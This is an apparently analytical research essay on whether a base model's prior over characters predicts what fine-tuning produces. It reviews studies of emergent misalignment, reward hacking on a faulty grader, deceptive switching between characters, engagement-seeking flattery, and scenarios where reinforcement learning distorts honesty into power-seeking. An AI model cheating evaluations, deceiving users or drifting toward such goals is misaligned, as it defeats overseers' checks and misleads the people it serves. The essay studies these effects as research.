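Insecure code is harder because the evidence from each example is much weaker. All the numbers in the following calculation are invented. Suppose there are two candidate characters, a careless coder and a malicious one, and the careless coder starts out 19 times as probable. A given completion contains a security flaw with probability 0.3 if the careless coder writes it and 0.5 if the malicious one does. Under the odds formula for conditioning, each flawed example multiplies the odds in favour of the careless coder by $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$, provided the examples are independent. After $n$ examples,

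$$\frac{P(\text{careless} \mid D)}{P(\text{malicious} \mid D)} = 19 \times 0.6^n.$$

After one training example, the careless coder still leads the malicious coder by about 11 to 1, so the commenter's benign model would be the natural prediction. But the malicious coder's probability has risen from 5% to 8%, as Marks's argument requires. The malicious coder overtakes on the sixth example and leads by about 9 to 1 after ten. The commenter and Marks can therefore each be right about the same two characters, depending on the amount of training.

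The result is also sensitive to the guessed probability that a careless coder produces a flaw. The table varies only this probability, keeping the initial odds at 19 to 1 and the malicious coder's probability of a flaw at 0.5.

| Probability of a flaw from the careless coder | Odds after 1 example | After 10 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | careless, 11 to 1 | malicious, 9 to 1 | malicious, over $10^{20}$ to 1 |
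| 0.45 | careless, 17 to 1 | careless, 7 to 1 | malicious, 2,000 to 1 |
| 0.50 | careless, 19 to 1 | careless, 19 to 1 | careless, 19 to 1 |
| 0.55 | careless, 21 to 1 | careless, 49 to 1 | careless, 260,000 to 1 |

Training increases malice and eventually makes it dominant if careless coders produce such flaws 45% of the time, but makes it rarer if they do so 55% of the time. The commenter's remarks about old repositories and Marks's remarks about egregious examples are in effect arguments about which row is correct. The PSM is compatible with every row until someone measures the likelihoods.

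The list of two characters could include others, such as the sarcastic and subversive people Marks and colleagues also mention. A sarcastic character might write flawed code as readily as a malicious one, and give outrageous answers without wanting to harm anyone. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues call the feature that most strongly controlled the harmful behaviour a "toxic persona", which sounds more like an abusive internet commenter than a competent saboteur.

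### Why real models stop short of one character

With 6,000 examples, the formula makes one character nearly certain in every row except the one where the likelihoods are equal. Real models do not behave this way. In the original experiment, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to some questions and ordinary ones to others, and even repeated samples of the same question could differ. This may be partly because a malicious character does not always answer maliciously, but the formula also treats each training example as independent evidence.

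The examples are not independent evidence about who is writing. If about a sixth of the data use the same command, the thousandth use of it adds little information. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 30% of careless coders always make a flaw and the rest never do, while half of malicious coders always make one and the other half never do. The average rates are still 0.3 and 0.5, so one flawed example still leaves the careless coder ahead by about 11 to 1. Ten flawed examples, or 6,000, leave the odds the same, because the first flaw has already ruled out everyone who never makes them. Whether the malicious coder eventually becomes more likely therefore depends on how flaws cluster within each type of coder, which the average rates don't show.

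Training settings also affect how much each example counts. With a higher learning rate, each example changes the model more, and further passes through the data repeat the same evidence. Developers choose these settings to make training work well, so there is no reason to expect one example to shift the odds by exactly as much as Bayes' rule prescribes.

Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, varied one such setting, the rank used in LoRA. LoRA leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, and the rank limits how complicated a change these can make. Cundy tried ranks from 2 to 512 and found the most misalignment at around 50. He suggests that a constrained method pushes the model to change its general character because it has too little room to learn insecure coding as a separate skill. That could explain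 why misalignment falls at high ranks, but would not by itself explain why it also falls at low ones. Perhaps training at very low ranks changes the model too little.

Other settings, such as the learning schedule, may matter less. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task. They looked for models that fitted the training data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong examples. If this holds more widely, a model's fit to the training data may predict its misalignment better than its learning schedule does. Cundy's result still means that a prediction should specify the rank.

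The weight given to each training example offers another way to fit the account to a result afterwards. In the invented example, three independent training examples would leave the malicious coder with a probability of about 20%. If that character always gave misaligned answers and the careless one never did, this would match the rate of misaligned answers on the eight questions. A defender who knew the result could say that 6,000 repetitive examples had counted as three. They could have said one if the rate had been 8%, or ten if it had been 90%. Without a separate estimate of how much the examples should count, the agreement would not be evidence for the account.

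### What to fix before training

To answer the commenter, researchers would need to settle several quantities before seeing any answers from the fine-tuned model. The first is the prior, which must describe the model they train. In the main experiment this was GPT-4o, whose earlier post-training had presumably made malicious characters much rarer than in its base model. Neither the number of malicious programmers on the internet nor a measurement on the base model would therefore give the right prior. Researchers could instead fine-tune a base model directly and use its own prior, since Wang and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in models without safety training, and Betley and colleagues later reported it in base models.

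Researchers also need the list of characters and the likelihoods. For each character, they need the probability of whole sequences of examples, because scoring the completions one at a time would hide the repetition. They could separately estimate how much an example counts under the chosen training settings by fine-tuning on a different dataset for which they already know the prior and likelihoods, and then keep that value for the new prediction.

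Finally, they need to know how often each character gives a misaligned answer to the test questions, because the characters' weights can't be worked out from the overall rate alone. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity on the test questions, before the narrow fine-tuning, could predict detailed alignment scores afterwards. The model therefore contains some information about the outcome before that training, but this result doesn't show that the weights of named characters can be predicted.

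With these quantities fixed, the PSM would predict a range for the rate of misaligned answers on a particular set of questions. If that range were 15% to 30%, a model that stayed benign would contradict the prediction. The PSM's defenders could not then explain the result by saying that most bad code comes from careless people, because they would already have stated how common careless characters were in the model and how much insecure code it would take to outweigh them.

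## The objection that fine-tuning does not follow sampling frequency

Even if researchers fixed all of these quantities before training and measured the prior perfectly, fine-tuning could still produce a different character from the one they predicted. Sampling shows how often a base model writes as each character, but fine-tuning uses gradient descent, which changes the network's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that most quickly reduces the error on the training data. This may lead to whichever character fits that data with the smallest change in the parameters, even if the base model rarely wrote as it. Long training may also build behaviour that none of the sampled characters had.

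### Measure and metric

A commenter on the PSM post proposed two terms for this, "measure" and "metric". The commenter pictures a pretrained network as a space of processes that generate text, most of them characters. A character's measure is how common or simple it is. The metric is how near one character is to another, judged by how much gradient descent must change the network to move from one to the other. In this account, fine-tuning involves as little learning as is needed to fit the data, so it favours characters that are near and have high measure. Emergent misalignment then happens because, of the characters that would produce the narrow bad data, the generally misaligned one is the nearest and has the highest measure. Fine-tuning a different model could have a different result, because another character might be nearest.

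The commenter's definition of measure combines how simple a character is with how common it is in human text, but a simple character isn't always common. For example, a character who answers every question with "no" is very simple but rare in human text. Sampling estimates only how common a character is.

Another commenter replied that fine-tuning with suitable settings approximates Bayesian updating, and suggested measuring how many bits of evidence would make a hypothesis likely. A character with a probability of 1% needs about 6.6 bits to reach even odds. By this measure, the distant characters would just be the improbable ones. But the measure works only if equally probable characters always need the same amount of training, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

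### When the rarer character is easier to reach

The invented medical example, which started with a careful expert at 95%, an ignorant Assistant at 4% and a malicious one at 1%, can show measure and metric coming apart. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that the expert never gives the wrong answers in the training data and that the other two give them equally often. Suppose also that the network stores a score $z_k$ for each character, with the characters' shares proportional to $e^{z_k}$, and that each score has its own parameter. Changing that parameter by one unit changes the score by $s_k$. A character with a large $s_k$ is near, because a small change in the parameters makes it much more probable. Gradient descent in very small steps then changes the scores at the rate

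$$\frac{dz_k}{dt} = s_k^2\,(r_k - p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the character's current share and $r_k$ is the share Bayes' rule would give it after one training reply. At the start, $r_k - p_k$ is $0.80 - 0.04 = 0.76$ for the ignorant Assistant and $0.20 - 0.01 = 0.19$ for the malicious one. If the two are equally near, the ignorant Assistant's score rises four times as fast. But $s_k$ is squared, so the malicious Assistant's score rises faster if that character is more than twice as near.

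The table gives the shares at the point where the expert has fallen to 5%.

| | Expert | Ignorant | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Ratio kept at 4 to 1, as in conditioning | 5% | 76% | 19% |
| Gradient descent, all equally near | 5% | 93% | 2% |
| Gradient descent, malicious three times as near | 5% | 1% | 94% |

A researcher who knew only the prior would expect the ignorant Assistant to dominate, but in the last row that prediction is badly wrong. Even when all the characters are equally near, gradient descent increases the more common character's advantage from 4:1 to more than 50:1.

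The prior still matters here, because a character with a share close to zero gets almost no push from the training data, however near it is. To predict the winner, a researcher would need both the shares and the sensitivities. Real networks don't store characters in separate parameters like this, so the sensitivities would be hard to measure, and the experiments below use various substitutes.

### Narrow and general misalignment

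In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues make the most direct comparison of two solutions. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. They wanted to know why it hadn't learned to give bad advice only on medical questions.

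Training a model to give bad medical advice without making it generally misaligned was surprisingly difficult. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not prevent general misalignment, even when bad advice made up only a sixth of the data. With enough good advice to eliminate general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. Training succeeded when it also penalised departures from the original chat model's answers on other subjects. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

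The general solution fitted the medical data better than this narrow one, with a smaller change to the parameters, and lost less of its fit when they added random noise to that change. When they removed the penalty and continued training the narrow model, it became generally misaligned again. A commenter suggested that small changes to the broad traits of the chatbot's persona have the largest effect on how malicious a model is, so training changes those traits first. Turner replied that this seemed reasonable.

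The general solution fits the medical data better, which is odd because both models can give bad medical advice. In the discussion, the researchers suggested that a narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and that its mistakes add heavily to its loss. Suppose a generally misaligned model gives every training reply a probability of 50%. A narrow model gives 55% to 98 replies in 100, but only 0.1% to the two whose questions it misclassifies as non-medical. The narrow model has the higher average probability, about 54%, but its average loss, $-\log p$, is also higher, at 0.72 compared with 0.69. The researchers had not yet tested this explanation.

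The general solution is closer than the narrow one to the original chat model in parameters, but farther from it in behaviour. Its KL divergence from the original model was about double that of the narrow solution, even on medical questions. The theorem about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty uses behavioural distance, by which the narrow solution is closer. Staying near the original model can therefore favour either solution, depending on which distance training limits.

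This experiment doesn't separate nearness from prior probability, because Turner and colleagues started from a chat model and did not measure how probable either character was beforehand. As one commenter pointed out, pretraining text contains many more characters who do all sorts of bad things, or none, than characters who do some odd combination of them. The general villain may therefore have been both nearer and more probable.

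The researchers also reported that training only layer 29, 30 or 31 of the 48 could give a narrow solution, while training the central layers gave general misalignment. A difference in prior can't explain this smaller result, because the starting model and the subject of the training were the same. However, the model also learned the bad medical advice poorly when only those late layers were trained, so the misalignment may have stayed narrow partly because there was less of it.

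### Distances between prompts

Zhao and colleagues' Persona Hierarchy Model also concerns distance. The learned behaviour spread less when the training prompt was further from the model's default state. To measure this distance, they ran 10,000 web passages through the model under each system prompt, averaged the internal activity at the last input token, and compared the directions of the averages. This is a distance between two states of one network, and it may differ from how far gradient descent has to move the parameters.

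When Zhao and colleagues trained the model to answer under the "playful" prompt as it did by default, the distance fell from 0.0221 to 0.0014. But that training must also have made the default character more probable under the playful prompt, so it changed both distance and probability. When they matched the playful prompt to other characters instead, distance predicted the spread poorly. Matching it to a "competitor" left a larger distance (0.0137) than matching it to an "amnesiac" (0.0100), yet the habit of mentioning goblins spread slightly further with the competitor. Zhao and colleagues present distance as a predictor of which prompts will confine a behaviour more, not as a calibrated estimate of how far it will spread.

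Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how near each test question was to the fine-tuning data. Before the harmful fine-tuning, they compared the chat model's internal activity on each of 822 questions from real chatbot conversations with its average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the nearer questions drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The corresponding correlation before fine-tuning was only −0.07. The −0.73 figure probably overstates the relationship, since they averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the strongest correlation.

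They argue that this counts against the idea of a general evil persona, which should be evil everywhere. When they simply instructed four models to be evil, the average correlation was −0.08, but the results varied widely between models. The correlation was +0.69 for Gemma-3-27B and −0.66 for Olmo-3.1-32B. Olmo's correlation after fine-tuning on insecure code was almost the same, at −0.65, so for Olmo at least, this test does not distinguish the fine-tuned model from one playing an evil character.

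Their results on format are harder for a simple selection account to explain. When they rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average across the datasets and models they tried. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similar sensitivity to length. A few well-behaved examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but this effect depended largely on differences in response length. A defender of selection could say that format and length are also evidence about the speaker. If so, a measurement of the prior would have to match the format of the fine-tuning data very closely.

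Li and colleagues measured the nearness of questions, but not the nearness of characters or the probability of any character. Their result is compatible with a malicious character gaining weight mainly in contexts that resemble the training data. That would still be selection, but it would depend on the context.

### Traits from characters the Assistant resembles

*Story Imprinting* (2026), a September paper from the research group Truthful AI, controls one kind of frequency directly. The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 short stories about people, presented as the Assistant's replies to requests for a story. In half the stories a helpful character gives advice, and in the other half a dismissive one does. In half of each set, someone also tells the adviser not to do something, which serves as a trigger. The helpful characters respond by talking about bees and the dismissive ones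 by talking about crows. The researchers repeated the experiment with bees and crows swapped, in case one was easier to learn.

In ordinary conversations after fine-tuning, the Assistant responded to the trigger with the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10%. When a system prompt made the Assistant dismissive, the preference reversed. The researchers call this the affinity effect. The effect largely held in DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, which they fine-tuned on the same stories and then prompted with sample dialogues to act as a helpful or dismissive speaker.

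They also found the effect for a trait that nobody had deliberately given the Assistant. They wrote stories in which a university's name appeared on objects such as a branded cup, leaving the name blank. They then filled in either an elite university or a less prestigious one. GPT-4.1 picked up the elite-university characters' habit 49.6% of the time and the other characters' habit 21.7% of the time. Because the name was filled in last, the two sets of characters did not differ systematically in anything else.

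These experiments show that resemblance matters even when both characters appear equally often in the fine-tuning data, but they do not control for how probable each character was beforehand. Before fine-tuning, a helpful speaker was presumably much more probable than a dismissive one in the Assistant's turn. If the Assistant's turn is a mixture of helpful and dismissive speakers, and the model learned both habits equally well, the rates of 50% and 10% could reflect shares of 5 to 1. Researchers could check this by measuring the shares before fine-tuning. The university result might have a similar explanation, since *Story Imprinting* notes that ChatGPT often answers "MIT" when asked where it would have studied. That answer comes from a post-trained model, but it suggests that a character's resemblance to the Assistant may be hard to separate from its probability of appearing as the Assistant.

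The paper also presents a different problem for the PSM. Writing a story about a man obsessed with bees does not show that the writer is obsessed with bees, so under strict conditioning the stories are very weak evidence about the Assistant. Pretraining also probably contained no character who was a helpful adviser and brought up bees when told not to do something. The researchers attached this new habit to an existing disposition in about 250 training steps. Sampling the base model beforehand would not have revealed the habit, though it might have revealed the disposition.

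### Behaviour that post-training adds

A low starting frequency may do little to restrain a behaviour that training rewards. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on programming problems with a faulty grader, which accepted any answer that defined its own test function and ran without an error. The model cheated this way in 0.0% of its answers before training and in 42% to 55% afterwards, depending on the system prompt. A prompt that forbade cheating made no difference. The initial rate was too low to show up in the evaluation, but it can't have been exactly zero, since reinforcement learning only reinforces what the model generates. Adding a penalty for departing from the starting model kept cheating at 0.0%, but it also removed most of the improvement in programming.

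Enough reinforcement learning can make a network capable even if it starts with no characters. Marks and colleagues cite Silver and colleagues (2017), whose networks started with random parameters and learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level without human games to copy. Language models start with much more than random parameters, and researchers dispute how much new ability post-training gives them. Guo and colleagues found that models struggle with unfamiliar ciphers. As counter-evidence, Marks and colleagues cite Donoway and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned small pretrained models on difficult chess puzzles and found that the models seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

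Both studies are about skills, and a model could learn chess without any change of character. The PSM allows for this. No character from pretraining knows the syntax that Claude uses to call external tools, and under the PSM, post-training teaches the model that the Assistant knows it. One commenter objected that this is more than shifting weight between existing characters, because the probability of an Assistant who knows the syntax rises from zero, which can't happen under Bayes' rule. A defender of the PSM has to define characters by their dispositions and let skills change separately, which seems reasonable for syntax but less so for a skill like manipulating people.

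Marks and colleagues report that Lindsey and colleagues (2024) and Minder and colleagues (2025) found a few features, or recognisable patterns of internal activity, that exist only in post-trained models. In the second study, these made up less than 1% of the total. Such features often relate to refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions, or the markers that separate turns in a conversation. Even a small fraction could matter a lot, because refusals are among the behaviours researchers most want to predict. The fraction may also be an underestimate if features inherited from pretraining are easier to interpret, as Marks and colleagues suggest.

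In their coin-flip experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5, unlike its base model, gave far more probability to the side of the coin that led to its preferred task. In the printed example, the preferred task was working out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and the alternative was writing a program to poison a city's water supply. To check that this wasn't a quirk of one prompt, they combined five preferred tasks with five disliked ones and tried each task on both sides of the coin.

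This result is hard to reconcile with strict conditioning. If the user reports the coin flip honestly, the chance of heads is one half whatever the Assistant's character, so evidence about the Assistant should not change it. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes, including the user's words. On this account, all the preferences still belong to the Assistant, and the network has no goals of its own. They also mention the possibility that the network itself has acquired the preferences.

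Leakage may well be the right explanation, but the forecast would still be incomplete, because a base model's prior over Assistants doesn't predict how far the chosen Assistant's traits will spread to other speakers. The remaining explanation is closer to conditioning. Post-training may have raised the probability the model gives to documents in which events go as the Assistant would like. In that case, researchers would need a prior over kinds of story as well as over characters.

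### Whether reinforcement learning distorts the character

The largest disagreement is about what happens as developers do more reinforcement learning. In the discussion of the PSM post, one commenter described the account in *AI 2027*, a scenario about the development of advanced AI. Its early stages resemble the PSM, in that pretraining produces machinery for simulating authors and post-training sets that machinery to simulate a helpful, harmless and honest chatbot. Later training on long tasks then gradually distorts that identity. The model's concept of honesty might shift to permit convenient falsehoods, or it might come to value helpfulness above honesty. Aims that once helped it serve people, such as acquiring information and resources, could become goals in themselves.

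Marks asked whether this meant the Assistant had become a worse character or the network had developed goals outside any character. The commenter answered that the goals would be the Assistant's, but that the distinction between the Assistant and the network no longer holds once training has made the model very different from a predictor of text. Marks then restated the view using the comparison with vertebrate forelimbs, saying that something descended from the Assistant would remain but would look less and less like any character from pretraining. He added that these possibilities are hard to distinguish by behaviour, since either could produce power-seeking or cheating on evaluations.

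Marks and colleagues describe another way training could produce a new tendency without changing any character. Suppose a base model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate a dishonest Alice. Or it might simulate Alice normally and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob truthfully says he doesn't know, and Alice is never asked, so neither character lies, but the system still deceives its users. A perfect measurement of Alice's and Bob's priors would not reveal the rule for switching between them, because training created it.

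A model might also learn to switch to whichever character keeps a particular user talking, even if none of the characters has that aim. One commenter wondered whether GPT-4o's "parasitic" interactions with some users had any precedent in pretraining text, and suspected that the model had learned how to maximise engagement during post-training. The commenter offered no measurements, and characters who flatter lonely people to keep their attention don't seem especially rare in fiction. Sampling from the base model could help settle this case. If such a character turned up regularly in conversations with lonely users, selection would be a plausible explanation. If it almost never did, the behaviour would more likely have come from the training itself.

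## Drawing candidate characters from a base model

A character prior depends on the frame, so each prompt has its own prior. This is a serious problem only if these priors differ a lot between prompts that describe the same situation. If ten ways of introducing a chatbot all gave a malicious character a probability between 1% and 2%, researchers could report that range.

### How much the prompt matters

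In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) measured how the prompt affects one narrow trait, the tendency to deny having an inner life. She used small base models from two families, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers publish checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). She presented each of ten items about inner life in five frames: a plain question-and-answer layout, the same question after a statement that the model has no inner life, a story about a chatbot, an indirect report of what a model answered, and a quoted claim with a question about what produced it.

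Šekrst drew 25 completions for each item in each frame. After four trillion tokens of training, OLMo 2 1B produced a denial in 41% of completions in the plain layout, 54% when the prompt had already said there was no inner life, and 10% in the quotation frame. The gap of more than 40 points between the last two exaggerates the problem, because the question in the quotation frame is who produced a sentence, not whether the speaker is conscious. The first two frames use the same question, and their rates differ by only 12 points even though one prompt supplies the answer.

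A less reassuring result comes from a comment on *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024). The commenter reported that Pythia-12B refused 13% of harmful requests given in a plain dialogue between a user and an assistant. When the commenter added two sentences introducing a curious user and a helpful, polite AI assistant, the model refused all of them, though some of the refusals were confused. Both prompts describe roughly the same situation, and a researcher could easily have picked either.

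### What a frame presupposes

Suppose researchers want to know what sort of character answers the question "My neighbour plays loud music every night. What should I do?" They could place the question in any of these frames.

| Frame | Text before the completion | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Bare dialogue header | The label "User", the question, then the label "Assistant" | Somebody whose role is to help is replying, possibly a human |
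| Dialogue with an AI | The same text after "The following is a conversation with an AI system" | The speaker is a machine, as in chatbot transcripts and some science fiction |
| News report | "A man who asked a chatbot about his neighbour's loud music was shocked when it told him to" | The reply was bad enough to be news |
| Story | "Tom typed in his question about the music. The machine paused, then wrote:" | The reply matters to the plot |
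| Forum thread | The question as a first post, then another member's username | A person with opinions is replying in public |

The news report makes bad advice likely before the chatbot has given any. It can show what kind of bad advice the model associates with chatbots, but it's a poor way to estimate how often they give it. In a similar example from a chat model, Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Since the opening already assumed a secret goal, the completion is weak evidence of how probable a scheming assistant is.

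A bare header leaves open whether the speaker is an AI. In Šekrst's plain layout, OLMo's base model wrote in the first person as an AI in only 0.8% of completions. Of all its first-person AI completions, 74% came from the story frame. Her layout used the labels "Q" and "A", and the label "Assistant" might have made an AI speaker more likely. Still, a malicious speaker sampled from a bare header may well be human. Since post-training makes the Assistant an AI, researchers should measure the prior both with and without specifying that the speaker is an AI.

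Kang and colleagues' prompts for base models are a good pattern to follow. Their forum frame contains the thread's title, the original post and the replies so far, and ends with the next speaker's username. Their chat frame also ends with a speaker's label. Neither frame includes instructions, since an instruction would be part of the frame and could favour some characters over others.

### Sampling speakers and questioning them

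For each frame, researchers draw many completions at temperature 1. They save each completion with its frame and use the two as the start of a longer text. In a dialogue, the user then asks another question, and the base model writes the same speaker's answer. In a story or a forum thread, another character or member can ask the question.

Every speaker gets the same questions, for example whether to tell a customer about a fault that nobody has noticed. Each question should go to a fresh copy of the saved text. Otherwise each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next question, and one careless answer could change the speaker for the rest of the interview.

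Researchers who simulate opinion surveys already do something similar. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024) introduced a method that uses life stories to give a language model the points of view of different respondents. *Anamnesis* (2026) describes a platform built on this method. A base model completes an interview with questions from a project that collected Americans' life stories, producing a story several paragraphs long. A language model then continues from that story to answer multiple-choice questions about the person's demographic traits. The platform indexes each story by these answers so other researchers can find the kinds of respondent they need.

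These interviews are designed for human respondents, and the labels cover traits like age and politics, so the stories can't provide a prior over assistants. But the long samples are useful because several paragraphs usually reveal more about a speaker than a single reply.

Even a long sample may not settle a speaker's traits, so *Virtual Personas for Language Models* samples several answers to each question and records their distribution. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) instead gets the distributions by giving the story to GPT-4o. GPT-4o assigns a trait with certainty if the speaker states it, as in "I'm a proud Democrat", and otherwise estimates probabilities. This takes fewer samples, but the estimates then depend on GPT-4o's associations with such people, so the base model's own continuations are a better source for a character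 prior.

If a saved speaker gives dangerous advice in half of the sampled answers, the speaker could be one erratic character, or the text so far could fit both a malicious character and a harmless one. As in the earlier example of rude replies, two answers in a row can distinguish these cases, so researchers should ask a second question after the first answer in some copies. An erratic speaker whose answers are independent will give dangerous advice both times in a quarter of those copies. If the text fits two consistent characters equally well, this will happen in about half of them, and the speaker should count half towards each character.

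The final step is to group speakers whose answers are similar. By Minder and colleagues' definition, a persona keeps its values across situations, so the questions should test each value in several settings. Grouping speakers by tone would put a polite saboteur with polite helpers.

### Building the list of candidates

A researcher who chooses the characters can influence the result without changing the samples. For instance, merging sarcastic speakers with malicious ones makes malice look more common. The researcher therefore needs to list the characters using a procedure that doesn't depend on what they hope to find.

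Researchers can write the list of characters before sampling. *The Assistant Axis*, which studies chat models, developed a list of 275 roles with the help of Claude Sonnet 4, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. It instructed the models to play each role while answering 240 questions, and used a judge model to check whether they had done so. A fixed list makes researchers look for characters that rarely appear in samples, but it contains only characters that its writers thought of. Instructing a model to play a role also shows only whether it can play that role, not whether it favours it.

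The same researchers gave two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", without saying who was speaking. They wanted to see how the completions changed when they altered the models' internal activity along the Assistant axis, and they drew 400 completions for each opening and setting. The judge model first summarised each completion in a few words. The researchers then settled on eight to ten broad labels, and the judge sorted the completions into these. The procedure would work equally well on unaltered samples.

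Open-ended sampling can find characters that nobody expected, but researchers choose the labels after seeing the data. To address this, they could form the groups using half of the samples, count how many of the other half fall into each group, and publish the groups before fine-tuning.

The list also needs a category for text without a character. In the discussion of *Concrete research ideas on AI personas*, which lists how best to discover persona archetypes as an open question, one commenter at first counted "wikipedia article" as a persona, then suggested keeping only sources that are humanlike or act like agents. If researchers drop completions without a character and don't report them, every remaining character will look more probable than it is.

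Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, give the most fully worked example of selection by clustering. They wanted a small set of characters with clearly different preferences, and proceeded as follows:

1. They took 15 paragraph-long descriptions of characters, plus the model's default Assistant.
2. Under each description, Gemma-3-27B saw pairs of tasks from a set of 500 and chose which one to do.
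3. From these choices, they estimated how much each character valued each task, which gave every character a profile of 500 scores.
4. They clustered the profiles and took one character from each cluster, treating a correlation above 0.75 as a sign that two characters were redundant.

They also measured Aura, a character who claims to have subjective experience. Aura's profile correlated at 0.79 with a poet's, so they used Aura to represent characters with similar profiles. They also kept a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker and an evil character. When they measured these six and the Assistant again on 6,000 tasks, no two profiles had a correlation stronger than 0.51.

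Gilg and colleagues applied this method to a post-trained model, which follows descriptions much more reliably than a base model does. To adapt it, researchers would replace the written descriptions with speakers sampled from the base model, and replace the choices between tasks with answers to the probing questions. They would also have to record the size of each cluster, because taking one character from each is fine for making a list but treats a type with 600 speakers the same as a type with six.

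The correlation threshold could treat two characters as duplicates even though they differ in an important way. A saboteur who behaves like a helpful assistant on nearly every task would have almost the same profile as a real helpful assistant, so the procedure would discard one of them. The probing questions therefore need to include many situations where the candidates would act differently.

A sensible list would combine both approaches, taking the common characters from open-ended samples and adding a few rare ones that matter to the forecast, such as the saboteur. Researchers have to commit to including those rare characters before they sample. However, Minder and colleagues describe a view on which post-training builds the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, rather than inheriting it from any one of them. If that's right, the finished Assistant may not resemble any sampled cluster,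 so researchers should also record how often individual traits occur together.

### Base models prompted as assistants

Most of the evidence on how base models behave as assistants concerns refusals. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) treated refusal as something models learn only in fine-tuning. Later that year, Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to three base models. On average, the base models refused 48% of them, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Both kinds of model refused 3% of harmless requests.

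Kissane and colleagues counted replies as refusals if they began with phrases like "I'm sorry". They used greedy decoding, so the 48% refusal rate does not estimate how probable a refusing character is. A model that had a 40% chance of refusing each request at temperature 1 could score zero.

A refusal is also weak evidence of the speaker's values. One of the three models, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained almost entirely on text older than ChatGPT, and it refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were often short and blunt, whereas its chat version gave long moral explanations. When the researchers altered its internal activity to encourage refusals, it often replied that it did not understand the request or could not do it. Counting refusals would not distinguish this character from one that refuses on principle.

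One commenter was not surprised that base models refuse harmful requests, because assistants in ordinary text often do. Another agreed and added that a base model would probably predict that a "henchman" would have fewer scruples. Researchers could test this by changing only the speaker's label, which would also show how much of the prior depends on that one word.

By 2026 there was little doubt that base models can refuse harmful requests, but their refusal rates varied widely. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports tests of base models from three families on 200 direct harmful requests. The Qwen model refused 97.5% of them, the LLaMA model 47.5% and the Ministral model 29.5%. The paper suggests that developers now filter pretraining data for safety or add examples of safe behaviour. Because the rates differ so much, a prior measured on one company's base model can't be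 assumed to hold for another's.

Few-shot prompting, which puts a few examples in the prompt, can replace fine-tuning to a surprising extent. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) tested a prompt with four sample requests and replies, one of them a refusal, on the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Keeping only the replies made little difference to the scores, and the models could still handle both harmless and unsafe requests.

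This suggests that an assistant-like character needs very little prompting to appear. But a prompt of this kind is a bad way to measure the prior, because its sample replies, like Askell's fourteen conversations, are already evidence about the speaker. It would measure the probability of each character after four training examples, which is close to what the prior is supposed to predict.

### What can distort the samples

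Recent base models were trained on web pages that include chatbot transcripts. These transcripts have changed how a model predicts an assistant will behave, so a measured prior that reflects them isn't wrong, but they make a successful forecast harder to interpret. If a base model imitates earlier chatbots and its fine-tuned version behaves like them too, the prior may simply reflect another company's post-training.

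Researchers can estimate how much this matters by using models with older training data and by searching the data itself. Šekrst found that the phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, the collection of text used to train Pythia. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer collection that approximates OLMo 2's pretraining data, and about 2,660 times per billion tokens in the sample dialogues used for OLMo's fine-tuning.

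The completions partly matched these counts. Pythia-410M seemed to write as an AI in 62 of 42,500 completions, but all 62 turned out to be accidental. OLMo's base model wrote as an AI more often, but mostly in stories. Šekrst had expected training on transcripts to make OLMo give the chatbots' standard denial of feelings by default, but it didn't. A small amount of chatbot text may therefore have little effect on the default speaker, although a model much larger than OLMo 2 1B might learn more from rare phrases.

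One weakness of comparisons with older models is that those models are usually less capable. LLaMA 1, for example, sometimes repeated the request. A better comparison would use two base models whose training data differs only in the text of interest. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) did this with safety text, by adding regular reflections on safety to the pretraining data. On a test of how often base models can be prompted into harmful completions, the rate fell from 9.9% to 2.9%, and to 1.0% with a variant of the method. Researchers could do the same with chatbot transcripts, but only for models small enough to train twice.

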